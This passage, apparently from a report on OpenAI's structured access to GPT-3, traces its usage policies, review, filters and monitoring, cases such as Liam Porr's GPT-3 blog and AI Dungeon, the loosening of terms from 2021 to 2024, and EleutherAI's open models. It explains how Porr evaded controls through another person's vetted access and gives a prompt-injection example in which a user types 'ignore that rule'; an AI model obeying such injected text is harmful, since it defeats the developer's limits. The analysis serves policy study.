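A second OpenAI staff member, whom Shevlane calls Robin, thought that only one of the company's biggest customers could send enough queries to steal the model, and that a few hundred dollars' worth would not be enough. That view now looks too relaxed, because distillation can need very few examples. A quota also can't distinguish copying from legitimate work that needs a lot of text. For example, one research group on the free academic programme became OpenAI's third-biggest customer for a couple of weeks, and OpenAI had to raise the awkward subject of cost.

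### Getting an application approved

Developers with API access had to choose an application that OpenAI's usage policy allowed. According to Shevlane, OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged the rest case by case, including applications that wrote social media posts. It also ruled out political applications, adult content, and sensitive or high-stakes settings such as psychiatry and credit checks.

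The policy was especially strict about open-ended applications. If a developer built a website that passed whatever visitors typed to GPT-3, anyone could use the model without applying to OpenAI, and the other controls would be pointless. Packt concludes from the guidelines that a narrow application like GPT Answers was "Almost-always approvable", but warns that OpenAI still decided each case separately.

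A policy like this only works if OpenAI can put its distinctions into words. Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI was happy for people with access to show GPT-3 to friends or quote it in a paper, but did not want them to put it on screen at a public talk in London and ask it about Mohammed. He found it very hard to write legally binding terms that would allow the first kind of use and forbid the second.

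Developers next had to pass a pre-launch review before their application could go live. Packt's *Going live* explains that an application counted as live once it had more than five users, even if they all worked for the developer's own company. To request a review, the developer filled in a long form with a link to a LinkedIn profile, a video of the application, and answers about its purpose and growth plans. OpenAI's staff considered how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. According to the form, OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a refusal or a request for more information. In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the company's team told a developer that the review's main purpose was safety, and that a high-level summary of the system should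 be enough.

Staff could ask for changes, such as making users log in. OpenAI also listed human review of the model's output and limits on the length or topic of the text. A developer could set a topic limit in the prompt. Shevlane gives the example of a mathematics chatbot that places a few sample questions and answers before each user's question. In one sample, somebody asks about an American presidential candidate and the chatbot says that it only answers questions about mathematics. The developer hopes that GPT-3 will continue the pattern and turn away other off-topic questions.

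OpenAI could automatically check that every query started with the approved prompt, but not whether users could get around it. So staff sometimes asked the developer for test accounts and tried to misuse the application. Robin said that, as far as he knew, few companies with APIs inspected their customers' products this closely. Even so, a two-day review based on a form and a summary mostly tested what the developer said about the product. Reviewers could catch a careless plan much more easily than a dishonest one, and they did not review applications with five or fewer users.

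### Once the application was running

OpenAI also built a content filter that sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe, according to its *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). OpenAI set the filter to be cautious, so it flagged more harmless text than it otherwise would have. Cameron's theory was that most developers are "well-intentioned but lazy" and will use a safety tool if they are given one that works. This approach relies on goodwill, and a stricter filter blocks more harmless text while a looser one lets more harmful text through. The filter also had no information about who would read the text.

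OpenAI also monitored the text going into and out of the model. By March 2021, more than 300 applications used GPT-3, which was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 120,000 words in eight hours, so OpenAI would have needed 37,500 people to read everything once. It built classifiers instead, including one for political text, which could help it notice if somebody was using GPT-3 for propaganda in a presidential election. Cameron wanted technology to do 95% of this work, with staff reviewing the remaining cases. The policy and safety teams also met regularly to discuss problems with the API. But a classifier only helps with the kind of problem it was built for, and OpenAI had to anticipate a problem or come across it by chance before it could build a classifier to find more cases.

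OpenAI's last resort was to end a developer's access by cancelling their API key, a kind of password that identified the developer's programs. Packt warned that developers who launched without approval could lose their key immediately and without notice, and might never regain access. OpenAI said it would also cut off applications that caused harm or had too few safeguards against misuse by their users.

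Ending access stops further use but doesn't remove text that people have already posted. Because cutting off paying customers is costly, Shevlane expected that OpenAI would usually get the developer to change the service instead. OpenAI relaxed many of these controls from late 2021.

### What an API adds to staged release

Shevlane argues that one advantage of this arrangement over releasing GPT-2 in steps was that OpenAI could judge each use separately. It could approve a mathematics chatbot and refuse a spam tool even though both ran on the same model, whereas with GPT-2 it could only choose which sizes to publish.

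Shevlane thinks this finer control also changed which risks OpenAI paid attention to. In 2019 it talked mainly about fake text spreading across the internet. Its GPT-3 guidelines covered the extraction of personal information, medical diagnosis, and software that sorts tweets by political sentiment. GPT-2 could probably have done many of these things, but there was little point in worrying about a specific use that OpenAI had no way to stop. Shevlane admits the change could also be explained by GPT-3 being more capable and OpenAI having had another year to think. His explanation is still plausible, and it suggests that a developer's published list of risks partly reflects what the developer can control.

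The API's other advantage was that OpenAI could tighten the rules if something went wrong. It could therefore offer the largest model straight away, instead of starting with a small one as it had with GPT-2. It would also find out about problems sooner than with GPT-2, because it could see what people were doing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a conference in 2021 that he thought AI developers in general needed to deploy systems gradually and keep the ability to pull them back. He rejected the idea of building a very powerful AI in isolation and releasing it once its makers were sure it was safe.

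Altman's principle applies to the model but not to the ideas behind it. OpenAI could close an account, but it could not stop competitors from using what GPT-3 had shown about scale. Shevlane compares this objection to the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He accepts that OpenAI had no control over those ideas, but still considers the API a stronger tool than anything before it.

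OpenAI also shared little of what it learned from watching users. It advertised selected applications, but when Shevlane finished his thesis in 2022, it had not published an analysis of what the full set of applications did. Outsiders could study how GPT-3 behaved, but they couldn't tell from OpenAI's publications how people were using it overall or how that use affected them.

### Liam Porr's blog

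In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, an undergraduate at the University of California, Berkeley, used GPT-3 to write a self-help blog. He did not have access to the API, so he found a PhD student who did and who agreed to run his prompts and send back the results. For each post Porr wrote a title, a short summary and the first couple of sentences. He then picked the best of five to ten GPT-3 outputs and edited it very lightly.

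Porr produced about a post a day for two weeks and submitted them to various sites, especially Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One post, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", reached the top of Hacker News. He wanted to show that GPT-3 could pass for a human writer, and he stopped when he felt he had. According to Shevlane, OpenAI had not noticed or stepped in.

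Porr got past OpenAI's controls by using the access of the PhD student, whom OpenAI had vetted. OpenAI had no application from Porr to review. At five to ten attempts a day, the whole project needed only 70 to 140 outputs, far too few to look like mass production. A filter would have had no reason to flag the posts, because advice about overthinking is harmless. The misuse was presenting them as a person's work, which happened on websites OpenAI did not run.

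Porr told Shevlane that this would be very difficult for OpenAI to police, because nobody can tell from the text alone whether it is being used well or badly. Hacker News readers, by contrast, could see how the posts were presented but had no record of where the words came from. OpenAI might have been able to match the posts with GPT-3's output, but only if someone had first suspected the blog.

The harm here was slight, and a campaign with thousands of posts would have been easier to notice in OpenAI's usage data and on the forum. Porr's success is better evidence about small, careful operations in which a person chooses the best output. Human selection had also helped GPT-2 in Kreps and McCain's first survey. Cameron said that OpenAI responded to Porr's blog and similar incidents by explaining its rules to developers more often. These reminders may deter a student who wants to show off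 the model, but they are unlikely to deter a propagandist.

### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon was an online adventure game in which players typed what they wanted to do and GPT-3 wrote what happened next. In April 2021 it emerged that some players were using the game to generate sexual stories about children. OpenAI, whose monitoring had detected this, asked the game's creators to add a filter to block such stories.

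Shevlane reports that players complained online that the filter flagged innocent phrases, such as "8-year-old laptop". Some were also upset about their privacy, because they had treated the stories as their own and software was now checking them for forbidden content.

Unlike the misuse in Porr's blog, this misuse was in the text itself, so scanning software could find it. OpenAI could also act on it, because the game depended on a model OpenAI controlled. If the creators had been running a downloaded copy of GPT-3, OpenAI would not have seen the stories and could only have asked the creators to address the problem. This is good evidence for Shevlane's second advantage, that an API lets a developer correct a mistake after release.

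It is weaker evidence that OpenAI could judge uses well in advance. Robin said that the company had been early to watch for political content, but that AI Dungeon had somewhat surprised it. Yet OpenAI said that open-ended applications were especially susceptible to misuse, and a game in which players can type anything is about as open-ended as an application gets. Some people used the game as a back door to GPT-3. One programmer quizzed a character called John to test whether the model could tell if a row of brackets was balanced.

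Most of the people the filter hurt were players who had done nothing wrong. AI Dungeon's creators had to respond to OpenAI's request or risk losing access, and the players had no say in either company's decision.

### The concentration of power

OpenAI wrote the usage policy, chose who came off the waiting list, reviewed their products and could shut them down. It also made money from the people it admitted. One criticism of structured access is that it gives the developer too much power, because a company may decide badly or in its own commercial interest and need not explain itself to anyone. For example, OpenAI privately agreed to a licence that gave Microsoft, a major investor, rights that nobody else could have.

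Shevlane accepts that an API centralises power in the developer's hands, because its purpose is to control what people do with a model. His first reply is that publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives no one a say over how others use it. This reply relies on two meanings of "democratisation". In AI the word usually means that more people can use a technology, while in politics it means that people can decide things together. The two can conflict here, because once a model is freely available, a majority that wants to forbid some use of it has no practical way to enforce the ban.

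Shevlane also doubts that free access to AI would mainly help the weak. Handcuffs are easy to buy, but they haven't spread the power to make arrests, because the police have the legal authority to use them. Similarly, an employee can't just start using AI surveillance on the boss. This argument is persuasive for surveillance, which is only useful to someone who already has authority or data, but less so for a language model. A freelance translator needs no special authority to use GPT-3, and could lose a livelihood if OpenAI closed the account.

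His most interesting reply is that APIs give governments something to regulate. His example is the then-current draft of the European Union's AI Act, which put duties on the "provider" of an AI system, roughly whoever develops it in order to put it on the market or into service. Suppose a university group publishes a language model, and a company fine-tunes it and sells the result. The draft's rules about training data ought to cover the original training. But the university was not a provider, because it never meant to put the model into service, and the company had not collected most of the data, so neither was responsible for the original training data.

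If the university offered its model through an API instead, it could restrict access to researchers, so that the rules would not apply, or open the model to businesses and accept the duties of a provider. An API would also make the rules easier to enforce. For example, the draft banned systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of elderly people, and a regulator could look for such systems more easily on one company's API than across a whole market.

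Shevlane rightly limits this claim to democratic countries, since a single point of control would be just as useful to a government that wanted to censor. His argument is also about what governments could do with APIs later. In 2020 and 2021, no regulator set the terms of access to GPT-3 or heard complaints from developers whom OpenAI turned down. Cameron told Shevlane that small companies like OpenAI should not be making these decisions, and that OpenAI was making them only because there were no decent rules or norms.

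## How GPT-3's terms of access were relaxed, 2021 to 2024

In March 2021, developers still had to wait for permission to try GPT-3, and OpenAI reviewed every application built on it before the public could use it. By November 2022, a developer in a supported country could sign up and launch an application the same day without telling OpenAI what it was for. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 in January 2024.

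The table lists the main changes and the reasons OpenAI gave for them. Several dates come from the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which goes back to February 2021.

| Date | Subject | Old term | New term | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2021 | Sign-up | Waiting list | Immediate access in supported countries | Progress with safeguards |
| 18 November 2021 | Content | General rules and case-by-case decisions | Nine banned categories, including adult and political campaign content | To clarify the rules; filters could not reliably judge adult content |
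| 14 December 2021 | Fine-tuning | Beta test | Open to all API customers | More reliable, cheaper and faster applications |
| 10 August 2022 | Moderation | Free content filter | Free, faster and more accurate Moderation tool | To help developers prevent misuse |
| 1 September 2022 | Price of the largest GPT-3 model | $0.06 per 1,000 tokens | $0.02 | Models had become cheaper to run |
| 25 October 2022 | Approval | Developers wait for a decision | Developers launch once they have submitted the form | An "outcomes-based approach" |
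| 9 November 2022 | Registration | Developers register each application | No registration | Automated and manual monitoring instead |
| 30 November 2022 | Use by the public | Through other companies' applications | ChatGPT, a free website | To get users' feedback |
| 1 March 2023 | Customers' data | OpenAI could train on it unless the customer opted out | Only if the customer opts in | Feedback from customers |
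| 1 March 2023 | Price of a GPT-3.5 model | $0.02 per 1,000 tokens | $0.002 | A 90% fall in running costs |
| 4 January 2024 | Original GPT-3 models | Available through the API | Shut down | Focus on chat models; better use of computing capacity |

### The end of the waiting list

OpenAI (2021) said that safety improvements over the previous year, including a content filter and models that followed instructions better, had allowed it to end the waiting list. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) quoted Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of products and partnerships, as saying that the rate of misuse so far had "been really, really low", but gave no figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds* reported that the wait was already short by then, so the change probably mattered most to people OpenAI would not otherwise have admitted.

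OpenAI in effect stopped vetting new developers, who could try GPT-3 in private, but they still needed its approval before opening an application to the public.

Access also depended on where a developer lived. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* reported that Cuba, Iran and Russia were among the countries left off OpenAI's list of places with access. James Kobielus, an analyst at the consultancy TDWI, asked what the criteria were, and who would decide to remove a country if developers there began abusing the API with their government's support. OpenAI's announcement did not explain the criteria.

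### Stricter rules on content

On the day it ended the waiting list, OpenAI published a list of content that users must not knowingly generate. It covered hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political content, spam, deception and malware. The political category included campaign material and any attempt to influence the political process.

OpenAI presented the list partly as a clarification, and had already been turning away political applications. It said it banned adult content because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. Kobielus thought this ban was too broad and pointed out that *Ulysses* and *Lady Chatterley's Lover* were once banned for descriptions that might violate OpenAI's rule.

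As more people gained access without being vetted, OpenAI had to rely more on software to detect misuse. Where the software could not distinguish acceptable uses from misuse, OpenAI banned the whole category. It said it intended to allow acceptable uses in some categories as its filters improved.

The rules on adult content took more than a year to relax. A February copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) still bans adult content and dating apps. The version that takes effect in November 2026 has no general ban on adult content, but it forbids sexual violence, intimate content made without consent and anything that sexualises minors. It also still bans political campaigning.

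OpenAI replaced some of its early bans on uses in sensitive settings with conditions. Under the February 2023 rules, companies could offer consumer products in medicine, finance and law if they told users that AI was involved and what its limits were. Companies still could not use a model to tell people whether they had a particular illness, and a qualified person had to review tailored financial advice. Chatbots had to disclose that they were automated.

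OpenAI also reconsidered its caps on the length of generated text. According to *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it had set them because people running past influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then ran a pilot study of longer outputs and found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke its policies. It came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the bigger danger. The pilot is unusually good evidence about a single control, because OpenAI tried going without the caps on a small scale first. It described no similar trial for the waiting list or pre-launch review.

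### Fine-tuning and embeddings

Four weeks after ending the waiting list, OpenAI let every API customer fine-tune GPT-3, a feature it had been testing since at least the summer. A developer uploaded a file of examples and ran one command, and OpenAI trained a custom version and served it through the API. OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021) says that fewer than 100 examples were enough to see a benefit. Keeper Tax, which finds tax deductions for freelancers, added about 500 examples a week and raised its accuracy from 85% to 93%. OpenAI chose to advertise these results, but they show why customers wanted the feature.

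In Shevlane's terms, this change relaxed the controls on modification but kept those on reproduction, because the altered weights stayed on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI justified the change only by the quality, cost and speed of customers' products, and did not claim that better safeguards had made it possible.

OpenAI has since begun to withdraw fine-tuning. According to *Deprecations*, its list of features and models it is retiring, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start after 7 May 2026. Existing customers will be unable to train new versions from 6 January 2027.

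OpenAI also sold embeddings, which turn text into a list of numbers so that software can compare texts by meaning. A help desk can use them to find the article closest to a customer's question even if the two share no words. Embeddings carry much less risk of misuse than generated text because people can't read them. OpenAI cut the price of embeddings in September 2022 and released a cheaper, more capable embedding model in December.

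### The end of pre-launch review

OpenAI removed pre-launch review in stages. In March 2022 it reworked its guidelines around what it now called "App Review", and in June it sorted applications into categories with requirements for each. From 25 October, developers no longer had to wait for an answer before launching. OpenAI's undated registration form matches this stage. It asks for a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of under two minutes. Developers can then launch immediately if their application follows the rules and sends "end-user IDs", which distinguish the application's users from one another so that OpenAI can trace abuse to one person's account instead of blaming the whole product. OpenAI dropped the registration requirement on 9 November.

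OpenAI stopped requiring approval before ChatGPT opened on 30 November 2022, so the interest that followed ChatGPT cannot have been the reason. Press reports placed the change in March 2023, when Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* reported that OpenAI would replace the review with a mostly automated system. But OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, the announcement behind this coverage, lists the removal of the review among changes made over the previous six months, which agrees with the changelog.

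OpenAI said that improved automated monitoring had made the change possible, and that reviewers had approved the overwhelming majority of applications. Review may have had more effect than the approval rate suggests. Developers with forbidden ideas may never have applied, because they knew OpenAI would look. Reviewers also asked some developers to make changes, such as adding a login, and an application that was safe only because of those changes would still count as approved. OpenAI did not say how many applications it had refused or asked developers to change.

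The Moderation endpoint, a free tool that developers could use to check text, was the safeguard released closest to the end of review. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced it on 10 August 2022, eleven weeks before developers could launch without waiting for review. The endpoint used classifiers based on GPT models to detect text that was sexual, hateful or violent, or that promoted self-harm. One customer, Inworld, used it to keep its virtual characters suitable for their audiences.

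The tool did not check for political campaigning, spam, deception or malware, all of which OpenAI banned. These are harder to recognise from the text alone. A polite sales email is spam if someone sends it to a million strangers, and a plausible product review is deceptive if the reviewer never bought the product. A human reviewer could at least ask what an application was for, but after November 2022 OpenAI had to infer this from how people used it.

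OpenAI kept other ways to detect misuse, including software that scanned for unusual patterns and staff who investigated them. Outsiders can't judge how well this worked, since the company published no comparison of misuse before and after the change.

### Prices and quotas

Price had also limited access. OpenAI's first paid plans took effect on 1 October 2020, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API* (2020), which cited a Reddit post by the researcher Gwern Branwen. The free trial ended after three months or 100,000 tokens, whichever came first. After that, the cheapest plan cost $100 a month for two million tokens, and the next cost $400 a month for ten million. The Next Web expected these prices to put GPT-3 out of reach of most hobbyists.

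OpenAI later replaced the monthly plans with payment by the token. A hobbyist who needed only 50,000 tokens a month then paid $3 for Davinci, the largest model, instead of $100. In September 2022 this fell to $1, and prices for the three smaller models fell by between a half and two-thirds. *The OpenAI API is now more affordable* (Angela, 2022), a staff member's post on OpenAI's forum, attributes the cuts to improvements that made the models more efficient to run.

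The next price cut, in March 2023, was larger but came with a new model. OpenAI offered gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, for $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, a tenth of the price of its existing GPT-3.5 models. GPT-3.5 is a later series developed from GPT-3. Davinci stayed at $0.02 until OpenAI retired it.

OpenAI's *Pricing* (2022) equates 1,000 tokens with about 750 words. A dollar therefore bought about 12,500 words from Davinci before September 2022 and 37,500 afterwards. Six months later, it bought 375,000 words from gpt-3.5-turbo. (These totals include the words that the customer sends as well as those the model produces.)

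Lower prices for generating text help people who misuse a model as much as anyone else. Generating a million 250-word messages would have cost about $20,000 at Davinci's original per-token price, but under $700 with gpt-3.5-turbo. A government could easily afford either amount, but the difference might matter to a petty fraudster.

This made quotas more important, and OpenAI kept them. In March 2022 it still described token quotas and rate limits, which cap how much and how fast a customer can use a model, as ways to monitor usage. By July 2023 it was also using them to ration hardware. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI offered GPT-4, GPT-3's much stronger successor, to all existing customers with a history of successful payments. It planned to raise their rate limits later, depending on available computing capacity.

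### ChatGPT and the general public

Until late 2022, OpenAI's changes mostly helped people who could write software, or at least wanted to open a developer account. ChatGPT then gave everyone else direct access to a model from the GPT-3.5 series. People could type a request into a website and ask for revisions to the response in ordinary language, without paying or describing a project to OpenAI.

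OpenAI had been especially wary of letting other companies build open-ended products like ChatGPT. But it ran ChatGPT itself, so it could see whole conversations and close users' accounts directly. ChatGPT was also harder to use in bulk at first because it had no official API.

OpenAI removed that obstacle on 1 March 2023, when it let developers use the same model in their own products. Other companies could then offer open-ended chatbots too. The examples in OpenAI's announcement included My AI, a chatbot for paying subscribers of Snapchat, an app with 750 million monthly users.

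The chat version of the API also separated the developer's instructions from the user's words by sending them as labelled messages. GPT-3 had received both as one continuous text. If the developer of a mathematics chatbot wrote "only answer questions about mathematics", a user could add "ignore that rule", and nothing in the format showed who had written which words. OpenAI said the new format lowered the risk of prompt injection, in which a user's text overrides the developer's instructions. Some risk remains because the model still receives everything as one sequence of tokens and has to learn which parts to obey.

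In the same month OpenAI changed its terms so that it could use text sent through the API to improve its services, including by training models, only if the customer opted in. Previously, customers had to opt out. OpenAI also said it would keep the text for 30 days by default. Businesses had worried about privacy and security. The shorter retention meant that OpenAI would have less old text to search when it investigated misuse.

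### The separate gate at Microsoft

Microsoft sold access to the same models under its own rules. It announced the Azure OpenAI Service in November 2021, the same month OpenAI dropped its waiting list, but only invited customers could use it. Customers also needed a well-defined application that followed Microsoft's principles for responsible AI, according to The Batch's *GPT-3 for All*. Microsoft's *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models* quotes Sarah Bird, who led its work on responsible AI for Azure, as saying that companies needed safeguards because GPT-3 had learned from internet text containing vulgar language, stereotypes and personal information.

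In February 2022, Microsoft's *OpenAI Service PREVIEW* still described access as by invitation only and told other interested people to apply to OpenAI instead. Microsoft began accepting applications from businesses at its Build conference that May, which TechTarget's *Microsoft invites access to Azure OpenAI Service, GPT-3* described as loosening access.

Microsoft declared Azure OpenAI Service "generally available" in January 2023. This normally means that any customer can buy a product, but Microsoft's *General availability of Azure OpenAI Service expands access* says only that more businesses can "apply for access". As late as July 2024, Microsoft restricted the service to approved enterprise customers and partners, who had to fill in a registration form and attest to each intended use, according to its *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*. Microsoft's training course *Describe Azure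 OpenAI's access and responsible AI policies* describes one registration for experiments and another before a customer could put an application into production. Customers also had to register to change the content filters or abuse monitoring.

For at least 20 months after OpenAI stopped asking developers to register applications, Microsoft still required them to. The requirement protected Microsoft's service and reputation, though it did little to keep GPT-3 away from people with bad intentions, who could go to OpenAI. It was also a sensible condition for letting a customer weaken the filters.

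### Deployment practices published with rivals

On 2 June 2022, after the waiting list had ended but before pre-launch review ended, OpenAI published *Best practices for deploying language models* with two competitors, AI21 Labs and the Canadian company Cohere. All three companies sold access to language models through APIs, but they hoped their recommendations would also be useful to organisations that released models in other ways.

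The companies recommended that developers forbid harmful uses such as spam, fraud and astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns), and build systems to enforce those rules. They also recommended that developers test their models, use human feedback to train them to behave better, and document weaknesses such as a tendency to write insecure code. They wanted developers to share lessons about misuse and to treat reviewers of model outputs well, for instance by letting them refuse particular tasks.

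Anthropic, Google and Microsoft issued statements of support. Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, welcomed the principles as a first step but wanted more voices from universities, industry and civil society. He wrote that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

The recommendations set no minimum standard and gave nobody the job of checking compliance, so each company could decide how strict to be. Under them, enforcement "may include" approval of applications, rate limits, filters and monitoring, so OpenAI could drop approval five months later without contradicting them. If competition was pushing the companies to loosen their terms, optional measures could not have done much to stop them.

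### The retirement of GPT-3

None of the changes let anyone download GPT-3's weights, though OpenAI did publish those of Whisper, a speech-to-text model, in September 2022. When OpenAI retired GPT-3, it directed customers to newer models on its own servers, and it still did so in its list of retired models in August 2026.

In July 2023, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would retire GPT-3, explaining that it wanted to invest in its chat API and make better use of its computing capacity. Chat models already accounted for 97% of GPT usage on its API. On 4 January 2024, OpenAI shut down all four sizes of the original model, along with the versions trained to follow instructions. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists 14 June 2024 as the date for removing GPT-3 from Azure.

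Applications that requested "davinci" would automatically get a replacement model, davinci-002. Customers who had fine-tuned GPT-3 had to train new versions, which OpenAI acknowledged was difficult. Those who used the old embeddings had to process all their texts again, at OpenAI's expense. OpenAI later scheduled davinci-002 to shut down on 28 September 2026.

This restricted researchers more completely than the waiting list had, because outsiders who relied on the API can no longer check results obtained with the original GPT-3.

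### Safeguards, competition and revenue

OpenAI usually attributed the looser terms to better safeguards, and the order of events is consistent with that. It had a content filter before it ended the waiting list, and it released the Moderation endpoint before it ended pre-launch review. It also kept its ban on adult content while its filters could not handle such material.

The instruction-following models are weaker support for relaxing access. OpenAI made them by fine-tuning GPT-3 to do what users wanted. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the original GPT-3 might write more requests of the same kind, whereas these models would write the explanation. OpenAI also found them less likely to produce harmful or false text. This reduces accidents, such as a customer service chatbot insulting someone. It does much less to prevent deliberate misuse, and a model that follows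 instructions well is also more convenient for spammers.

Competition explains the timing of the first big change at least as well. In 2019 AI21 Labs had held back a model out of respect for OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, but in August 2021 it launched Jurassic-1 Jumbo, with 178 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Anyone could sign up and try it immediately, and AI21 advertised that "unlike OpenAI's GPT-3, this approach is open to everyone". Developers who wanted to serve large numbers of users had to apply. Three months later OpenAI adopted almost the same arrangement, with open sign-up and approval before launch.

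In 2020, the machine learning instructor Jay Alammar predicted that competitors would offer free tiers and lower prices. By the time OpenAI cut its price from $0.06 to $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, the start-up Eteria was advertising access to BLOOM, an openly released model of GPT-3's size, for $0.04. According to *OpenAI Slashes its Prices by 50%* (Pandey, 2022), the cut made OpenAI cheaper than Cohere but still twice as expensive as GooseAI. OpenAI said its models had become cheaper to run, which may well be true, but cheaper rivals also gave it a reason to pass the savings on.

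It is less clear that competition led OpenAI to end pre-launch review. AI21 had also required developers to apply before they served large numbers of users, at least when it launched. But by the time OpenAI ended its review, people could download several large models and build on them without anyone's approval.

Revenue probably played some part throughout. Axios noted that ending the waiting list should help OpenAI's business grow, and OpenAI justified fine-tuning only by its benefits to customers' products. After the review ended, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that one of the company's biggest priorities had been working out "how do we become super friendly to developers?" Reviewing each application by hand also took staff time, and would have taken more with every new customer.

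The comparison with Microsoft supports a commercial explanation for OpenAI's decision to stop requiring approval. The two companies sold the same models in the same market, but Microsoft kept requiring approval. Large companies expect paperwork when they buy from Microsoft. OpenAI wanted to attract programmers with weekend projects, who may give up if they have to fill out a form. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Microsoft may also have had less confidence in automated monitoring, or more to lose from a scandal.

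A shortage of computing capacity explains the later restrictions better than the earlier relaxations. OpenAI said the shortage affected GPT-4's rate limits and was one reason it retired GPT-3. But OpenAI abolished its waiting list in 2021, which a company short of capacity has little reason to do, so it must have expected to have enough capacity or to find it.

It is unclear from the dates how much each motive contributed, partly because a single change often served several motives. OpenAI wrote in March 2022 that it had not originally developed the instruction-following models for commercial reasons, but customers overwhelmingly preferred them. Rate limits meant to curb spam also helped customers control their spending. The most useful missing figures are the number of applications that reviewers refused or made developers fix, and the rate of misuse before and after November 2022. With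 those figures, outsiders could at least tell whether the review was working as a safeguard when OpenAI ended it.

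## How others built GPT-3-class models, 2021 to 2022

OpenAI could enforce its terms only on people who needed its servers. If another group published the weights of an equally good model, a developer whom OpenAI had turned away could use that model instead. Other customers might stay with the API for convenience, but they could leave if they didn't want to accept its rules.

Shevlane points out that OpenAI's restrictions could work even if other companies had similar models, as long as those companies restricted access too. Cohere and AI21 Labs both did, under usage rules much like OpenAI's. AI21 evidently based its terms on OpenAI's documents, because its own name in them often linked to OpenAI's charter. But a single open release could undo the effect of these restrictions. Robin, one of Shevlane's sources at OpenAI, worried that an open model would undercut the company's rules, especially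 among people at "the low end of the ethical scale".

A comparable copy of GPT-2 was online about six months after OpenAI announced the original. A copy of GPT-3 took about two years, mainly because GPT-3 needed far more computing power to train.

### The computing barrier

Researchers measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token in the training run. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, roughly 124 times the 2.5 × 10²¹ or so for GPT-2. A chip that did 150 trillion useful operations a second could train GPT-2 in about six months but would need 65 years to train GPT-3.

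The cost rose in proportion. A copy of GPT-2 cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000, while *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate of at least $4.6 million for GPT-3 at cloud prices. Few universities would spend that much on a project that might yield one paper. Cameron, Shevlane's other main source at OpenAI, recalled the head of engineering at a North American university telling him this.

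The work required unusual engineering as well as money. GPT-2 generally fitted on one chip. At two bytes each, GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, over four times the memory of the largest Nvidia chip then on sale, and training needs much more. Developers therefore had to split the model across many machines and keep them all busy. Connor Leahy told Shevlane that he could not have done this alone, as he had with GPT-2, but that "five to 10 good engineers" could.

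OpenAI's paper described GPT-3's design in detail, so secrecy mattered less. Robin thought computing power was by far the scarcest resource and that the data and algorithms were less sensitive.

Cameron called the barrier around GPT-3 "tiny" and thought it would hold for a year at best. Other companies could build such a model in about that time, but it took longer for anyone to give one away. The best record of both is Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), which covers nine models. Cottier reports that DeepMind had produced a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind kept Gopher secret for another year and never released the weights.

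### EleutherAI's attempt

Leahy founded EleutherAI in 2020 with Sid Black and Leo Gao. He had withheld his copy of GPT-2 the year before, but he wanted an open GPT-3. He thought future models could be extremely dangerous and that researchers with little money needed to look inside GPT-3 to learn how to control its successors. Nobody yet knew how to make such systems safe in anyone's hands, and keeping them from bad people seemed trivial to him by comparison.

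EleutherAI started with the training text. CoreWeave, which later supplied EleutherAI's computing, says that no public dataset of the necessary size and quality existed. EleutherAI assembled an 825-gigabyte dataset, The Pile, without any funding. Removing duplicate passages alone took several days of computing.

Getting chips was harder. Google's free programme, which had supplied chips for the GPT-2 copies, lent enough for EleutherAI's smaller models but could not lend enough for long enough to train a full GPT-3. By December 2020 the group was ready to give up.

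In March 2021 Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI by then, criticised Google's help. He complained that Google advertised its responsible AI principles while enabling others to release models that it did not have to answer for. An EleutherAI member replied that the person running the programme knew exactly what EleutherAI was doing and had discussed it with the group several times.

CoreWeave rescued the project. It had mined cryptocurrency and was becoming a cloud computing company, so it owned many Nvidia chips, but none of its staff knew how to train large models. EleutherAI agreed to test its hardware and work out what such training required. In return, CoreWeave bought the equipment and let the group train a model on it and give the model away. Because of the global chip shortage, hundreds of chips CoreWeave had ordered had not arrived when Shevlane interviewed Leahy in April 2021.

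Meanwhile, EleutherAI released smaller models, starting in March 2021 with two of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. GPT-J followed that summer with 6 billion, and The Decoder judged it equal to Curie, OpenAI's second-largest GPT-3 model. GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, was not released until February 2022, which EleutherAI (2022) blamed on a year of shipping delays, technical trouble and debugging. Black (2022) describes it as the largest model of its type with public weights, to the team's knowledge.

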